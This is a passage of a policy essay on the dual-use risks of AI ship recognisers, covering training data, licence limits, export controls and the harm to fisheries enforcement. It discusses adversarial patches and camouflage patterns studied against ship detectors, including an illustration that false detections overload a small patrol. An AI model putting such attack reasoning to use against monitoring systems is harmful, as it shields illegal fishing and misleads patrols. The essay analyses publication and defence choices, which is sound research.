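The sharing can also happen without any agreement. FFI trained its classifiers on photographs from shipspotting.com that hobbyists had already labelled, work that a defence institute would otherwise have to pay for. Løkken and colleagues downloaded the photographs in September 2017, when the site had millions, a large share of them showing military vessels.

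Few of the photographers probably expected their pictures to train a military classifier, let alone to help disguise a frigate from one. The paper credits the people who took the frigate pictures it prints, but a credit doesn't give them a say in how their pictures are used. Asking the site to remove its warship photographs now would achieve little, because anyone may already have copies. Removing them would also deprive the public of a record that doesn't come from navies. Outsiders learned about the dark paint on Russia's Black Sea warships from observers' photographs.

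### What a licence can prevent

Civil providers of vessel data mostly try to control how people use it. Global Fishing Watch's *License and Rate Limits* allows only non-commercial use of its data services and requires account holders to represent an organisation that supports the sustainable use of the ocean. Global Fishing Watch can withdraw access at any time. But the terms do not single out military use, and a navy that patrols its country's fishing grounds could plausibly qualify for an account.

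Ai2 limits how detailed and how current its public vessel data is. Its surveillance service, Skylight, detects about 1.3 million vessels a month in satellite images. According to Skylight, these detections supported a record seizure of illegal fishing boats in a protected area in Panama. The public map runs 48 hours behind and omits live tracking, and only authorised users can see detailed vessel information. A ship travelling at 10 knots can be 480 nautical miles from its mapped position by the time it appears, so the map is little help to anyone trying to intercept it.

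This delay stops casual misuse but not misuse by a capable state. Ai2 has published the detection models behind the map, and Sentinel-1 images are free, so a navy with a few engineers could process new images itself.

A licence could close part of that gap. Ai2 says its OlmoEarth models, which analyse satellite images, are "at the heart of Skylight". The company Voxel51 says the OlmoEarth licence bars military use. An older licence, Ai2's *ImpACT License Low Risk*, required anyone who passed on a model to pass on its restrictions too.

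Such terms may deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but they will hardly deter a smuggler or a hostile navy, and the developer cannot see who runs a downloaded model. A ban on military use is also hard to apply at sea, because many countries enforce their fishing laws with warships, and the US Coast Guard is legally one of the armed forces. A strict ban could exclude the patrols that the model was meant to help, but an exception for fisheries enforcement would let a navy install the model and then use it for something else.

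### What attack researchers publish and withhold

Researchers who attack recognisers have to decide how much of the attack to hand over. Three of the studies on ships made different choices.

| Study | What readers receive | What they would have to build themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Løkken and colleagues (FFI) | The method, the network designs, the source of the photographs and pictures of three patterns | The classifiers and the generators |
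| Liu and colleagues | The method, the settings and results on a public dataset | The detectors and the patches |
| Reifschneider | Evaluation code, configurations, results, image annotations and processed ship tracks | The detectors, the motion models and detailed patches |

Because FFI published its work openly, other researchers can test the central claim with new classifiers and more frigates, though apparently nobody has done so. The published work is of limited use to an attacker. The printed patterns were made for particular networks and mostly failed against others, so copying one onto a hull would probably achieve nothing. The method is more useful than the patterns, but general methods for making patches had been public since 2017.

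Liu and colleagues introduce ship detection by describing civil uses such as search and rescue and fisheries management, and they present their attack as a way to reveal weaknesses in ship detectors. They describe the attack in enough detail for a specialist to repeat most of it. That detail also lets readers find mistakes they could not have found from a success rate alone, such as the transfer gain, which differs between the paper's table and its text.

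Reifschneider acknowledges that his findings on speed, route and warning time could help attackers as well as defenders. He withheld the trained detectors, the fitted models of normal motion and the detailed patches. Other researchers can still recompute his reported detection and false-alarm rates from the processed tracks, but to check his patch results independently, they would have to train new detectors and make new patches.

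He also did not redistribute his pictures of hostile boats, but he published a list of where each one came from, so others can reassemble the collection. The list helps others verify his work, but it weakens the protection gained by withholding the detectors. His patches hid boats less often when the attacker had less access to the model. But patches made on a different size of YOLO still hid some boats, and a skilled attacker could train such a detector on the same public pictures. Withholding the weights therefore makes an attack slower and less reliable, but does not prevent it.

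Withholding the motion models probably matters less than it appears to. Reifschneider recommends that each port set its limits from local traffic, so the limits in his experiment would not match those of a real port. The port needs to keep its own limits secret, and it can do that even if every research paper is public.

### Whether secrecy would stop an attacker

People who favour publishing research on attacks argue that defenders cannot fix weaknesses they do not know about. A large navy can pay a team to attack its own systems, but a small coast guard using a free model depends on what others publish. Publication also exposes exaggerated claims, which matters because some results in this field are based on six photographs.

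The first argument for restriction is that the same small coast guard may read about a weakness and have no engineers to fix it, while a well-funded smuggler reads the same paper and hires an engineer to exploit it. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software can warn its maker privately and wait for a fix before they publish. But when most image-recognition models share a weakness, there is no single maker to warn, and nobody can tell when the last vulnerable system has been replaced.

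Open recognisers leave civil users more exposed to attack. Anyone can download a published detector and use its exact weights in a white-box attack, whereas navies can keep their models' weights secret. The agencies with the least money may therefore run the systems that attackers know best. For satellite radar the danger is still largely theoretical, because Lemeire and colleagues knew of no attack on SAR recognition outside a simulation. It would become more serious if someone showed that real reflectors could reliably hide a ship or cause it to be misclassified.

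The benefit of keeping this research secret depends on what attackers can do without it. A smuggler can already disguise a small boat as a fishing boat and leave the transponder off. Reifschneider cites the use of physical disguise in real attacks as a reason for publishing. His patches never produced a harmless label, so they would help a smuggler less than nets and a coat of paint.

A frigate is much harder to disguise, so a computed pattern could help its owner more. But frigates belong to states, and a state can set up its own laboratory, as Norway did. Keeping research on attacks secret would slow such a state only slightly. It would most hinder people who have neither a good disguise nor a laboratory, and at present they would gain little from patches that fail against unfamiliar models.

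On current evidence, the case for publishing methods, success rates and failures is good. The case for publishing a finished pattern that works against a recogniser in service is much weaker, because defenders can learn nearly as much from a new measurement on a public model. This judgement would have to change if researchers found a pattern that made many unknown models mislabel ships. Such a pattern would save even a skilled attacker most of the work, and plain disguise would no longer be an adequate comparison.

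### Export controls and publication rules

Export controls restrict sending certain goods, software and technical knowledge abroad. Many governments base their lists of controlled dual-use technology on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 states. The lists describe particular items and do not automatically cover ordinary software that recognises ships in photographs. A recogniser built into a missile would more likely come under the stricter rules for weapons.

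US rules on dual-use exports generally exempt software and technology that are publicly available. They also exempt the results of research that scientists intend to publish and are free to share. European Union rules have a similar exemption for public information, but their research exemption covers only basic science without a specific practical aim. An unpublished study of how to make a frigate look civilian would probably not qualify for that research exemption.

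Under these exemptions, a researcher who shares sensitive material with only a few trusted people may face more paperwork than one who publishes it. If a trained model were on a control list, its developer might need a licence to send the weights privately to one foreign colleague, yet under the US dual-use rules could lawfully post them publicly.

In January 2020 the US Commerce Department introduced a narrower control, temporarily restricting exports of certain software for training neural networks to find objects in satellite images. The restriction applied only to software with a specific combination of features, including a graphical interface for selecting examples. The department later extended it, but temporary controls can lapse, so an exporter in 2026 would need to check the current list.

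Rules based on computing power would miss ship recognisers altogether. A US rule of January 2025 would have controlled the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, before the government announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The winning xView3 model took just over 63 hours to train. Even on 100 processors, each performing 10¹⁴ operations a second, that would come to

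63 × 3,600 × 100 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.3 × 10²¹ operations

which is more than 40,000 times below the limit.

Researchers and those who pay them mostly decide what gets published. Governments can classify work, and a military sponsor can demand to review a paper before it appears. If a sponsor has the right to block publication, the work can also lose its research exemption under US export rules. Outside such arrangements, neither US nor EU law generally requires computer scientists to get permission before publishing an attack on a recogniser. Formal US reviews of dual-use research mainly concern biology. Some AI conferences ask authors to consider possible harms, but authors can do so and still publish every setting of their attack.

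### Who bears the harm

Deceiving a fisheries recogniser mostly harms people who never see its output. Paolo and colleagues cite a 2009 estimate that illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing accounts for more than 20% of the world's catch, though its age makes it a rough guide at best. Global Fishing Watch points to fishing communities in developing countries, where depleted stocks reduce both incomes and food supplies.

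A small coast guard is easy to overload. Suppose its software flags 20 vessels a week, of which 8 are fishing illegally, and its only patrol boat can inspect 5 of them, chosen at random. It would catch two offenders a week on average:

5 × 8 / 20 = 2

If an attack hid half the offenders, the patrol would choose among 16 vessels and catch an average of 1.25 offenders a week. If the attack instead added 20 false ships, the average would fall to one. In this invented case, adding false ships protects the offenders better than hiding half of them, and also sends the patrol boat to empty water. A richer coast guard could send an aircraft to check the doubtful contacts.

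Recognition errors can harm people even when nobody has attacked the system. Global Fishing Watch calls the fishing activity it identifies "apparent rather than certain" and tells users to rely on it at their own risk, but the crew of a wrongly suspected boat never accepted that risk. If another system copies only the label "fishing" or "dark", its users may never see the warning.

The term "dark" is particularly unfair to small boats. Bellingcat's *Global Fishing Watch Map*, a guide from a group of open-source investigators, warns that relying on AIS may favour monitoring vessels that carry it over small local boats that don't. Adding satellite detections reduces this gap, but it also makes a legal boat without a transponder look as if it is hiding.

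The consequences of that suspicion have grown. When Global Fishing Watch announced the xView3 competition, its partners hoped it would improve patrols and prosecutions. By 2026, according to DefenseScoop, the US Navy and Coast Guard were boarding and seizing stateless or dark oil tankers, and Pentagon leaders had stressed that special forces might search such ships. Those operations concern tankers rather than village fishing boats, but if the same data reach both fisheries patrols and these operations, an error that once led to an unnecessary inspection could lead to an armed boarding.

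Fishing crews may switch off their transponders if they believe the signals help a foreign navy choose targets, even if that belief is wrong. Fisheries officers would then lose data from crews that had been reporting honestly, and a cargo ship's crew would find the boats harder to notice at night. The software would also have more dark vessels, those not broadcasting their position, to flag.
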